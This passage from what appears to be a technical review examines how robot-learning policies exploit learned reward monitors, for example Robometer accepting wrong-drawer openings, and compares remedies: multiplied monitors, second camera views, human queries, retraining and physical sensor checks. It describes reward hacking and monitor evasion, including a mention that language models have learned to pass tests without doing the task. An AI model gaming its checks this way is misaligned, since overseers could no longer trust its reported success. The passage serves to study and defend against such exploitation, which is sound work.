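The same two monitors worked much better when Luo and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's, so that a rollout needed a high score from both to earn much reward. The table shows changes in percentage points on the second drawer layout.

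| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Success classifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Both multiplied | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The product clearly beat Robometer, but it was no better than the classifier alone. The difference in success between the product and the classifier was −0.3 points, with a margin of error of 2.2. Robometer's score therefore did not measurably improve success once the team had a classifier for this task.

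The stacking task gave the same result in the restricted set-up. Training on LIV, the older image-matching model, produced between 2 and 6 successes out of 64 with the blue decoy. Multiplying LIV's score by a classifier's score raised this to between 52 and 63, and the classifier alone reached between 50 and 63. The classifier was an ensemble of three small networks, but Luo and colleagues didn't compare it with a single network during policy training, so the experiment doesn't show whether using three helped. The stacking classifier also took a lot of labelling, with 2,536 labelled examples compared with 384 for the drawer classifier.

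Another option is to take the lowest score from several monitors. With yes-or-no verdicts, this means accepting a rollout only if every monitor accepts it. If A, B and C make independent errors at the rates above, together they accept only 0.6% of wrong-object failures. But if each also rejects 10% of successes at random, together they reject 27% of successes.

Requiring all three monitors to agree rejects more successes, but this is worthwhile when their false acceptances are independent. The gap between the acceptance rates of successes and wrong-object failures is then 72 points, compared with 63 when the team averages the monitors. If all three monitors accept the same 60% of wrong-object failures, requiring agreement removes none of those errors and still rejects more successes, so the gap shrinks from 30 points with one monitor to 13 with three.

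### A second camera

A combination of monitors can be the same model judging images from different cameras. Guan and colleagues tested this with the scripted robot that stacked cubes or placed them in a tray. When the judge accepted an attempt from its usual camera, they showed it an image from another camera and kept the attempt only if the judge accepted both.

They compared this second view with two other safeguards. One raised the minimum score for accepting an attempt. They used labelled test images to set that minimum so that, of the type of failure the judge accepted most often, at most 5% would pass. The other asked the judge whether the gripper was still holding the cube, and rejected the attempt if the answer was yes.

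The table shows final success rates, averaged over five training runs. Filtering by the true outcome gave 97.0% in every setting.

| Judge, task and camera | Judge alone | Stricter threshold | Grasp question | Second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, tray, front | 75.6% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| 27B, tray, oblique | 84.6% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| 8B, stack, oblique | 85.6% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
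| 27B, stack, oblique | 87.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| 8B, stack, front | 91.4% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 93.8% |
| 27B, stack, front | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| 27B, tray, front | 95.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| 8B, tray, oblique | 96.4% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 97.4% |

With the second view, success stayed between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight settings. The stricter threshold did as well in most of them, but in one it lowered success from 91.4% to 72.8%. In that setting, the threshold was 0.995, and only about a third of the successes in the test images reached it, so the policy had far fewer good attempts to learn from. The grasp question lowered success by a similar amount in the same setting.

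The evidence that a second view beats a stricter threshold is weaker than the table suggests. Guan and colleagues set a rule in advance for deciding whether these repairs worked, and the results failed it overall. They expected the second view to help most in three settings where the judge's scores poorly separated successes from the main type of failure it missed. In one of them, the 8B judge with the tray and front camera, the second view gained 4.8 points over the stricter threshold, with an interval from −0.6 to 10.2. In the other two, it did no better than the threshold.

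The benefit of a second view also depends on which camera provides it. Guan and colleagues used labelled test images to choose the camera with the fewest relevant failures accepted, among those with at least 75% of successes accepted. In the rim probe, the 27B judge accepted every low hover from the oblique camera, so adding that view to the front one would remove none of the 148 false acceptances. Adding the side view instead would leave at most 16.

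The number of queries per attempt grows as the policy improves, because the second query happens only after an attempt passes the first. A policy whose attempts pass 60% of the time needs 1.6 queries per attempt, and one that nearly always passes needs almost two. The simulator could render any view without extra hardware, but a physical robot needs another camera with a clear view of the object.

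### Asking a person about the highest scores

Retraining can correct a failure that every available monitor accepts, if someone labels the failure. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The reward was the logarithm of the success probability that a classifier assigned to the current camera image.

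At fixed intervals, the system showed a person the image with the highest success probability since the last query and asked whether it showed a success. It then added the label to the classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than the more usual approach of asking about the images a classifier is least certain of. Their explanation is that exploitation produces false acceptances, which can only occur among images the classifier scores as successes.

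This rule would suit the drawer task, where 13 of Robometer's 16 highest-scoring rollouts on the second layout were wrong-object failures.

Singh and colleagues also used VICE (variational inverse control with events), an earlier method that retrains the classifier without asking anyone for more labels. It treats the images the user supplied as successes and the states the policy visits as failures. If the policy finds a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that pose soon enters the training data as a failure.

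They tested each version on the real arm, with ten trials per task:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Visited states as failures | Human queries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelve book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Users answered 25 queries for the mug task, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. They also supplied 80 example images of success for each task.

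Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, but the gap between the first and last columns is far too large to be explained by chance in the test trials. Preventing exploitation may not account for the whole gap. In simulation, a reward given only for true success, which cannot be exploited, also failed in most runs on the two harder tasks. The retrained classifiers probably helped partly by giving more reward as the robot got closer to success, as Singh and colleagues also suggest.

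### How retraining can turn against successes

Labeling every state the policy visits as a failure becomes a problem once the policy starts to succeed, because some of those states are real successes. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure in a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, built by a different group than the one that ran the drawer experiments. The procedure adds all the visited states to the classifier's training set with failure labels and updates the classifier after each iteration.

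Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of the user's success images and visited images, and a share *q* of the visited images show real successes. If it can tell success from failure but cannot tell who produced an image, the best probability it can assign to a success is

1/(1 + *q*).

This is 99% when 1% of the visited images show successes, 67% when half do and 50% when all do. The same image of a correctly shelved book therefore gets a lower score as the policy improves. (Most visited images come from partway through an attempt, so *q* stays below the policy's success rate.)

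If the reward is the score itself, this may not do much harm, because successes still score higher than failures. But if the reward depends on the score passing a fixed threshold, this can eliminate the reward entirely. At a threshold of 0.85, this classifier would reject every success once *q* exceeded 18%.

A real classifier might also learn to tell the user's images from the policy's, perhaps because the lighting changed between them, and then score the policy's successes as low as its failures. This is an inference from how the labels work. The problem would be most likely with few example images, and Singh and colleagues note that VICE can need several thousand examples to avoid overfitting. In theory, the full version of VICE corrects for how likely the policy was to take each action, so the learned score matches the true success probability once training settles.

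Human queries counteract the problem by adding some of the policy's own successes to the success examples. This may be why the two methods worked better together, but the experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

### Collecting difficult failures first

A team can avoid this by labelling difficult failures before policy training and then keeping the classifier fixed. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, did this for four tasks in which a Franka arm inserted parts, such as a memory module into a mainboard. For each task, they recorded about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. A person moved the robot by remote control and held down a button while the part was correctly in place, so labelling took little extra work.

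They deliberately included failures that looked like successes, such as a part that was only partly inserted, one that sat unevenly, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. The last is close to a wrong-object failure. The classifier then stayed fixed throughout training, with a threshold of 0.85.

The resulting policies succeeded in 98 to 100% of their final attempts. Johannsmeier and Narang state that the difficult examples reduced false acceptances, but they didn't train a policy without those examples for comparison. The policies also learned from 20 demonstrations, and a person corrected the robot during training whenever it went wrong. This gave the policies plenty of guidance that didn't depend on the classifier, and less opportunity to learn behaviour that it wrongly accepted.

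Collecting failures in advance works only for failures that somebody thinks of or happens to record. The classifier from the drawer experiments drew on a broader set, since three-quarters of its labelled rollouts came from policies that Luo and colleagues had trained or used as starting points during development. They froze the classifier before the reported runs. Its results on the second layout are probably the best evidence here that labelled failures from earlier policies can make a reward safer, though they cover only one task and the labels came from a simulator.

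### A retrained monitor as a test

A monitor that keeps changing can't provide a stable record of progress. If it accepted 70% of rollouts last week and 50% after retraining, the policy may have become worse or the monitor may have become stricter. Rescoring last week's rollouts with the new version would distinguish these explanations, but the monitor still wouldn't be independent, because the policy trained on its verdicts. Training may have reinforced any failure that the monitor still accepts.

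The labels from active queries don't provide a fair test either. The system picked those images because they scored highly, so the share of failures among them is a poor estimate of how often the policy fails or how many failures the monitor accepts overall. In the drawer example, 13 of the top 16 rollouts were failures, but that doesn't mean the policies failed 81% of the time. A team therefore needs some randomly chosen rollouts whose labels it never uses for retraining, as well as a monitor or human judge that plays no part in training or selection.

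### Optimising less

All these remedies change the reward. A simpler approach is to keep the reward and limit how much the policy optimizes it, either with a stronger KL penalty or by stopping early. This needs no extra monitor or labels, but in the drawer experiments it only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues found that these failures became more common as the policy moved further from its starting point, at every checkpoint they evaluated.

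On the second layout, stopping after 10 of the 40 rounds would have avoided most of the rise in wrong-object failures but lost most of the gain in success. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's score raised success much more with no clear change in wrong-object failures, a result that no stopping point matched.

A weak KL penalty did little to prevent exploitation in two runs in the restricted set-up. The penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.04, discouraged the policy from favouring some of its 24 noise inputs over others. Wrong-object failures still rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other. With 24 inputs, the KL divergence can be at most ln 24, or about 3.2, so the penalty could never exceed 0.13. By comparison, an attempt that scored one standard deviation above its group earned an advantage of 1.

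A much larger coefficient would have limited wrong-object failures, but it would also have kept the policy's success rate close to where it started. Distance alone is a poor target, because the drawer policies trained on true completion moved almost as far as those trained on Robometer, yet their wrong-object failures did not increase as much.

Limiting optimisation helps more when strong optimisation would reverse an early improvement, as in the earlier calculation for the second drawer layout. A limit near the peak in success would prevent most of the later damage there and keep rare failures with extremely high scores from dominating. But the training score keeps rising after the peak, so the team would need true outcomes or a monitor outside training to find it. Even at the peak in that calculation, wrong-object failures outnumbered successes.

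## Can physical measurements replace the learned judge?

Even after monitors are retrained or combined, a model usually still has to infer the outcome from images. For some tasks, a sensor can measure the outcome directly. If the task is to open the middle drawer, a sensor on that drawer can measure how far it moved, and opening the upper drawer doesn't change the reading. Physical checks like this can replace a learned judge when success depends on a few measurable quantities, but they miss anything nobody thought to measure.

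### Where images fail

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested how well vision-language models judge finished robot attempts. They gathered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 in simulation, and kept each source's success or failure labels. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. In most of the others, someone staged the mistake or altered the recording afterwards.

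They tested 13 models: six general-purpose ones, two trained for robot work, and five trained to judge success or detect failure. Each model received the instruction and images of the attempt. The table shows balanced accuracy for five of the 13 models. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Average over sources | Staged tabletop errors | Wrong object or wrong placement | Contact-rich assembly |
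|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 90% | 79% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 95% | 71% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69% | 90% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 85% | 57% | 54% |
| RoboReward-8B | 62% | 82% | 52% | 50% |

In the assembly clips, a person steers a Franka arm to assemble and take apart pieces on a standard task board from NIST, the US standards institute. No model scored above 60%. With only 124 clips, the top score has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the average across all 13 models was 52%.

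Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the visual evidence each judgement needs. Models do well when they can recognise a failure by seeing which object moved, and poorly when the outcome depends on whether two parts touch. This explanation is less certain than the scores because it comes partly from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure. They also thought models mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object, but RoboReward was close to guessing on the source with many such failures. That result fits its record on the drawer task.

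When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt a success. In one clip, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's written reasoning described the apple as clearly inside the bowl. Gemma's reasoning was also longer for its wrong answers than for its right ones, so too little reasoning doesn't explain its errors.

Cropping the images helped a little. When Gemini first marked the region needed to judge the outcome and then judged only that region, its average rose from 77.3% to 79.7% and its assembly score from 56.7% to 59.1%. The best variant for assembly used Gemma as the judge, with everything outside the region blacked out, and scored 65%. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored only 55% on assembly.

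Despite these results, cameras can be useful for contact tasks. Johannsmeier and Narang's image classifiers, each trained on about 4,500 images of a single insertion task, supported policies that succeeded in nearly every attempt. The weakness seems to arise when models judge unfamiliar parts from a view of the whole workspace. Four of the 14 sources also recorded force or sound, but the benchmark didn't test whether those recordings would help.

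### From a sensor reading to a verdict

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact with other objects uncertain. A physical check measures one or more such quantities and applies a rule to the readings. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Task | Measurement | Rule for success | A failure that still passes |
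|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Position encoder on the drawer | Open by at least 54 mm | The robot also opens another drawer |
| Pour 200 g of water | Scale under the cup | Between 190 and 210 g | The robot spills another 50 g on the table |
| Insert a peg | Force at the wrist and depth | Full depth, with a rise in force at the end | The peg is in the wrong hole of the same size |
| Grasp an object | Touch sensors and finger spacing | Steady contact while the arm lifts | The object is the wrong one |
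| Connect a plug | Electrical signal | Signal present | The plug isn't fully seated |
| Place a block | Motion-capture markers on the block | Within 1 cm of the target | The gripper still holds the block |

An encoder converts movement into counts. One with 4,096 counts per turn resolves about 0.09 degrees, which is just under 1 mm at the edge of a door 60 cm wide. That is far more precise than most household tasks need, provided someone has recorded the reading for the closed position.

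One reading is often not enough. In the insertion example, a high force could mean that the peg has reached the bottom or jammed at the entrance, so the rule also needs the depth. In the pouring example, a second scale under the jug would reveal the spill, because the jug would lose 50 g more than the cup gained. The same measurement could detect the coffee-bean spills mentioned earlier.

Gao and colleagues warn that a closed gripper doesn't confirm a secure grasp, and that the intensity of a touch signal isn't a direct measure of force. Lifting the object is a better test, because the effect of a weak grip is then visible.

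### Robots that labelled their own success

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes a large grasping experiment that used a physical test of success. Seven robot arms practised picking up about 1,000 different objects, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the gripper held an object above a set height at the end. To confirm this, the robot dropped whatever it had picked up, and the system compared images to find what had changed, a method called background subtraction.

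The check is only partly physical because it still needs a camera. But after the object is dropped, detecting whether something has appeared in the scene is easier than judging visually whether the fingers have a firm hold.

The robots made over 580,000 grasp attempts in several weeks. At five seconds per label, a person would have needed about 800 hours to judge them all. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that a policy trained only on stored attempts picked up 86% of objects absent from its training, and that another 28,000 grasps raised this to 96%.

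This labelling works because picking up any object counts as success. If the instruction were to pick up the red cup, the same check would also accept a blue cup. Adding a camera model to identify the object would bring back the kind of error the physical test avoids.

Schoettler, Nair and colleagues trained a robot to insert a USB plug with a reward based on an electrical signal (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, 2019). The reward was 1 when the connection was live and transmitting, and 0 otherwise. They describe this as the exact true reward for connecting a cable. The reward requires no model of what a connected plug looks like, and many factories already test connections this way.

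Only one of the three connectors allowed a connection to be detected automatically. For the other two, the reward came from comparing the camera image with a picture of the finished insertion, or from the distance to the target. Both kinds of reward worked when the learned policy added corrections to a simple hand-written controller, which succeeded in all 25 trials on each connector. When the assumed target was 1 mm off, the better image-trained policies succeeded in only 64% of trials on one connector and 76% on the other. A position-based check needs similarly careful calibration.

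The SERL software package uses the position of the robot's hand to reward inserting a component into a circuit board, so it needs no extra sensor. Luo and colleagues report that, starting from 20 human demonstrations, the policy trained in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 100 test trials. Researchers at another university set up a peg-insertion task with SERL in under three hours, including hardware and software.

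The position test uses the hand's position as a substitute for the part's, which works only if the gripper holds the part rigidly. If the part slides back between the fingers, the hand can reach its target while the pins stay outside the holes. If the same test also judged the 100 final trials, neither training nor testing would have revealed this error.

Instrumented task boards put the sensors in the object the robot handles instead. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a competition in which robots had to find an internet-connected electronic board on a table and carry out a sequence of insertions, presses and other operations. The board's circuitry automatically recorded which milestones each robot completed, but referees still had to reset and reposition the board before every trial of up to ten minutes.

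Building sensors into a board takes work that a general-purpose model avoids, and the finished board covers only one set of tasks. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) presents three boards for industrial work and compares six combinations of sensors and policies on a single task, cleaning and reinserting a cable connector. The connector is fibre-optic, so testing the connection itself would need a light signal instead of an electrical one. The target cable was the only one on the board, so the robot could not pick up a neighbouring cable.

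Force control and other industrial sensing also require expertise. *Benchmarking Off-The-Shelf Solutions to Robotic Assembly Tasks* (Lian, Kelch and colleagues, 2021) tested ready-made industrial systems on the NIST boards and found them expensive, dependent on expert set-up and unable to recover from errors. Those systems performed the assembly rather than checking it, but a team adding sensors to its own robot would probably face some of the same problems.

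Many researchers still rely on people to judge success. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator judged whether a robot had inserted a plug, a memory module or an Ethernet connector, although all three parts make electrical contact when fitted.

### A connector check in full

A check based on one signal is easy to satisfy by accident. The following example, with invented numbers, combines four conditions for a plug that is fully seated at a depth of 12 mm.

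1. The intended socket registers a live connection to the plug.
2. A distance sensor beside the socket measures an insertion depth of at least 11.5 mm.
3. The gripper is open and at least 3 cm from the plug.
4. The first three conditions hold together for two seconds.

Each condition removes a failure that the earlier ones could accept:

| What happened | First condition that rejects it |
|---|---|
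| The plug rests beside the socket but looks inserted from the camera | Live connection |
| The plug is in the neighbouring socket | Live connection, because the intended socket has no signal |
| The contacts touch, but the plug is 2 mm short of full depth | Insertion depth |
| The gripper is holding the plug in place by force | Gripper released |
| The plug springs back half a second after release | Two-second hold |
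| The plug is fully seated and stays there | None |

The distance sensor should measure the plug rather than the robot's hand, because the plug can slip in the gripper and the hand's position doesn't show where the plug is after release.

The gripper condition also stops the robot from passing the depth check by pressing on the plug. Without it, a policy trained on the first two conditions might learn to push indefinitely. The two-second hold rejects a plug that touches the contacts only briefly.

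But strict rules can reject real successes. Suppose the sensors take 100 readings per second and each reading independently has a 0.1% chance of missing the connection. Requiring 200 perfect readings in a row would reject 18% of properly seated plugs. Allowing up to two missed readings would cut this to about 0.1%. A loose cable might instead cause a burst of missed readings, which a team would want the check to reject.

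The four conditions still accept some failures. They don't show whether the robot bent another pin, scratched the case or used the wrong cable, and they don't test whether a latch has engaged. For the memory module, *Event2Reward* counts a fully inserted and seated module as a success, even if the retaining clips haven't engaged. That may be enough for an experiment on insertion, but not for a computer that has to be shipped. To test the latch, the robot could pull gently on the part and check that the connection stays live.

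The team also needs to estimate how often the whole check is wrong, for example by having a person inspect some accepted and rejected plugs. Wan and colleagues note that benchmarks report the error rates of their success checks far less often than the success rates of the policies.

### A can pushed instead of grasped

The connector check examines only the last few seconds, so it ignores how the plug reached the socket. Many simulated benchmarks have the same limitation because they test only the final positions of objects.

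In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs with a simulator's success check as the only reward. Each attempt earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. Average success on 12 simulated two-armed tasks rose from 38.3% to 68.8%.

In one task, the robot had to move a can to a pot. All the demonstrations showed it grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down, but after reinforcement learning the policy pushed the can across the table instead. In another task, the demonstrations also used a grasp, and the policy learned to push one object into place beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and present it as the discovery of a more efficient strategy.

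Whether pushing the can violates the instruction depends on the instruction's wording and purpose. If the instruction is to move the can next to the pot, pushing it there satisfies it. The demonstrations show one way of doing the task, and the reward doesn't require the policy to copy it. Treating every departure from a demonstration as a failure would also rule out useful improvements.

But if the instruction is to pick up the can and place it next to the pot, pushing the can violates it, and the final-state test falsely accepts the result. Accepting a push is also wrong if the user has good reason to expect a lift, for instance because the can is open and full. The policy can't infer that reason from a reward that is the same for pushing and lifting.

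On this reading, a test that checks only the final state allows pushcut, which becomes exploitation only when the instruction requires a grasp. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but the published rates don't separate pushes from grasps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from pushing.

Wan and colleagues write that, so far, only language models have been shown to learn to pass such a test without doing the task. Pushcut may be the closest robot example, but it isn't a clear one.

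A check can include the path as well as the final state. Wan and colleagues describe how temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, turns such requirements into scores. The score is positive if a rollout satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For the can, two rules might be

lift score = greatest height above the table − 3 cm

force score = 5 N − greatest contact force.

A rollout that raises the can to 8 cm and presses with at most 4 N scores 5 cm for lift and 1 N for force, so it passes both checks. A push leaves the can on the table, so its lift score is −3 cm. Since the two scores have different units, a team would have to rescale them before combining them into one reward.

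SafeManip, one of the systems in Wan and colleagues' survey, checks simulated rollouts against rules about the order and timing of events. These rules require the simulator's exact state, and SafeManip doesn't yet run on physical robots. Adding more rules about how the robot must do a task also limits which behavior passes the check. For example, a rule requiring a lift would reject a push even when pushing was safer.

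### What the sensors don't cover

In the drawer experiments, the true-completion reward measured the right outcome but depended only on the middle drawer's position, as a reward based on an encoder on that drawer would. It avoided most of the rise in wrong-object failures that Robometer caused, but the policies still opened the upper drawer somewhat more often because the reward did not penalize this.

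To penalise that behaviour, the team would need a sensor on the upper drawer too. If the instruction could name any drawer in the cabinet, every drawer would need one. Even then, the sensors would not detect a cup that the robot knocked off the top of the cabinet. A camera covers all of these objects at once, which is the main practical advantage of a learned judge.

Sensors and test objects also change with use. Schoettler and colleagues found that their USB adapter became smoother and easier to insert as it wore, so they replaced it periodically. Wear could raise the success rate without any improvement in the policy, even if the electrical signal stayed accurate. They also recalibrated the force readings before every attempt. Luo and colleagues say that force sensors can be noisy and that the right hardware and calibration can be difficult to get.

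A policy could also act on the sensor directly. In a hypothetical pouring task, if the robot rests its hand on the cup with a force of half a newton, the scale reads about 50 g too high. A policy rewarded for the scale reading could learn to press on the cup. Waiting until the hand has moved away, as in the connector check, removes this particular error.

Judging whether a robot acted "gently", or met a similar description, takes several measurements. A force limit would catch a hard impact, but the right limit differs between a metal can and an egg. Smooth movement isn't enough either. Wan and colleagues describe a smoothness measure that helps select training demonstrations, but point out that a smooth attempt can still fail while a jerky one succeeds. A useful rule for gentleness would have to combine a force limit for the particular object with a separate test that the robot finished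 the task, because otherwise a policy that never touched anything would rank as the gentlest.

Tidiness is even harder to measure. A team could measure whether the books are upright and the cups are in the cupboard, but these rules encode one person's idea of a tidy room. A policy might satisfy them while hiding everything else under the bed. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that completing the motions of washing a cup doesn't establish that the cup is clean. Cleanliness needs its own criterion, such as a test for residue. For tidiness, a person or a learned judge probably has to remain part of the check.

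### Using both kinds of check

A physical reward can also be too sparse to learn from. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed completely when the starting policy never succeeded, and brought negligible improvement when it succeeded less than 5% of the time. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success to compare with the failures. A learned score can give credit for partial progress, while a physical check prevents a failure with a high learned score from receiving as much reward as a success.

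One way to combine a physical measurement with the learned judge is to make the judge's score conditional on the measurement. In the drawer task, a rollout would receive Robometer's score only if the sensor on the middle drawer registered enough movement. This would remove the reward for wrong-object failures, but also the partial credit for getting closer to opening the right drawer.

A partial veto would keep some of that credit by multiplying the scores of failed rollouts by a number *k* between 0 and 1. The weak-optimisation rule from earlier gives an estimate of how small *k* must be. With the first drawer policy's starting shares and average scores, successes contribute 0.110 to the overall average reward and failures contribute 0.210 × *k*. Wrong-object failures earn 0.61 × *k*, so they become less common from the start only if

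0.61*k* < 0.110 + 0.210*k*,

which means that *k* must be below about 0.27. Cutting the reward for failures to 30% would therefore still allow a slight initial rise in wrong-object failures, while cutting it to 20% should not. This estimate assumes a perfect sensor and uses average scores, so a team would have to test it on individual rollouts.

This sensor-based veto seems untried on a physical robot. It should reject fewer successes than the simulated rule against moving unnamed objects, because it checks that the required movement happened instead of forbidding all other movements.

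A team can also use physical measurements to audit a sample of the learned judge's verdicts. If it has ten pouring stations, it could put accurate scales at one of them and rotate the robots through it. Suppose the team measures 400 attempts and finds 136 failures, of which the learned judge accepted 64. The judge's false acceptance rate is then about 47%, with a margin of error of 8 points. If the judge also rejected 8 real successes, it accepted 80% of all attempts, although only 66% succeeded.

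As in SureSim, the team could subtract that 14-point difference from the judge's acceptance rate at the other stations, as long as the robots, scenes and policies were similar. The team would have to repeat the audit after retraining a policy. SOAR's developers did a comparable audit with human labels. Sensors would make such audits cheaper to repeat, but using them this way also seems largely untested for monitors that supply a training signal.

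The third use, as a held-out test, already has several examples. In the drawer experiments on a real arm, the policies trained on scores from images, but success depended on how far the drawers moved. The competition board is also a physical test, although the competition didn't examine whether any policy had exploited a learned reward. Gumbsch and colleagues tested their pot-lid policies by measuring the position of the robot's hand.

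A held-out physical test is useful even if it covers only part of the task. If a policy's Robometer score rises but the policy opens the middle drawer no more often, the team knows the extra score came from something else. The test should measure the object whenever possible, which in the pot-lid experiment would have meant measuring the lid instead of the hand.
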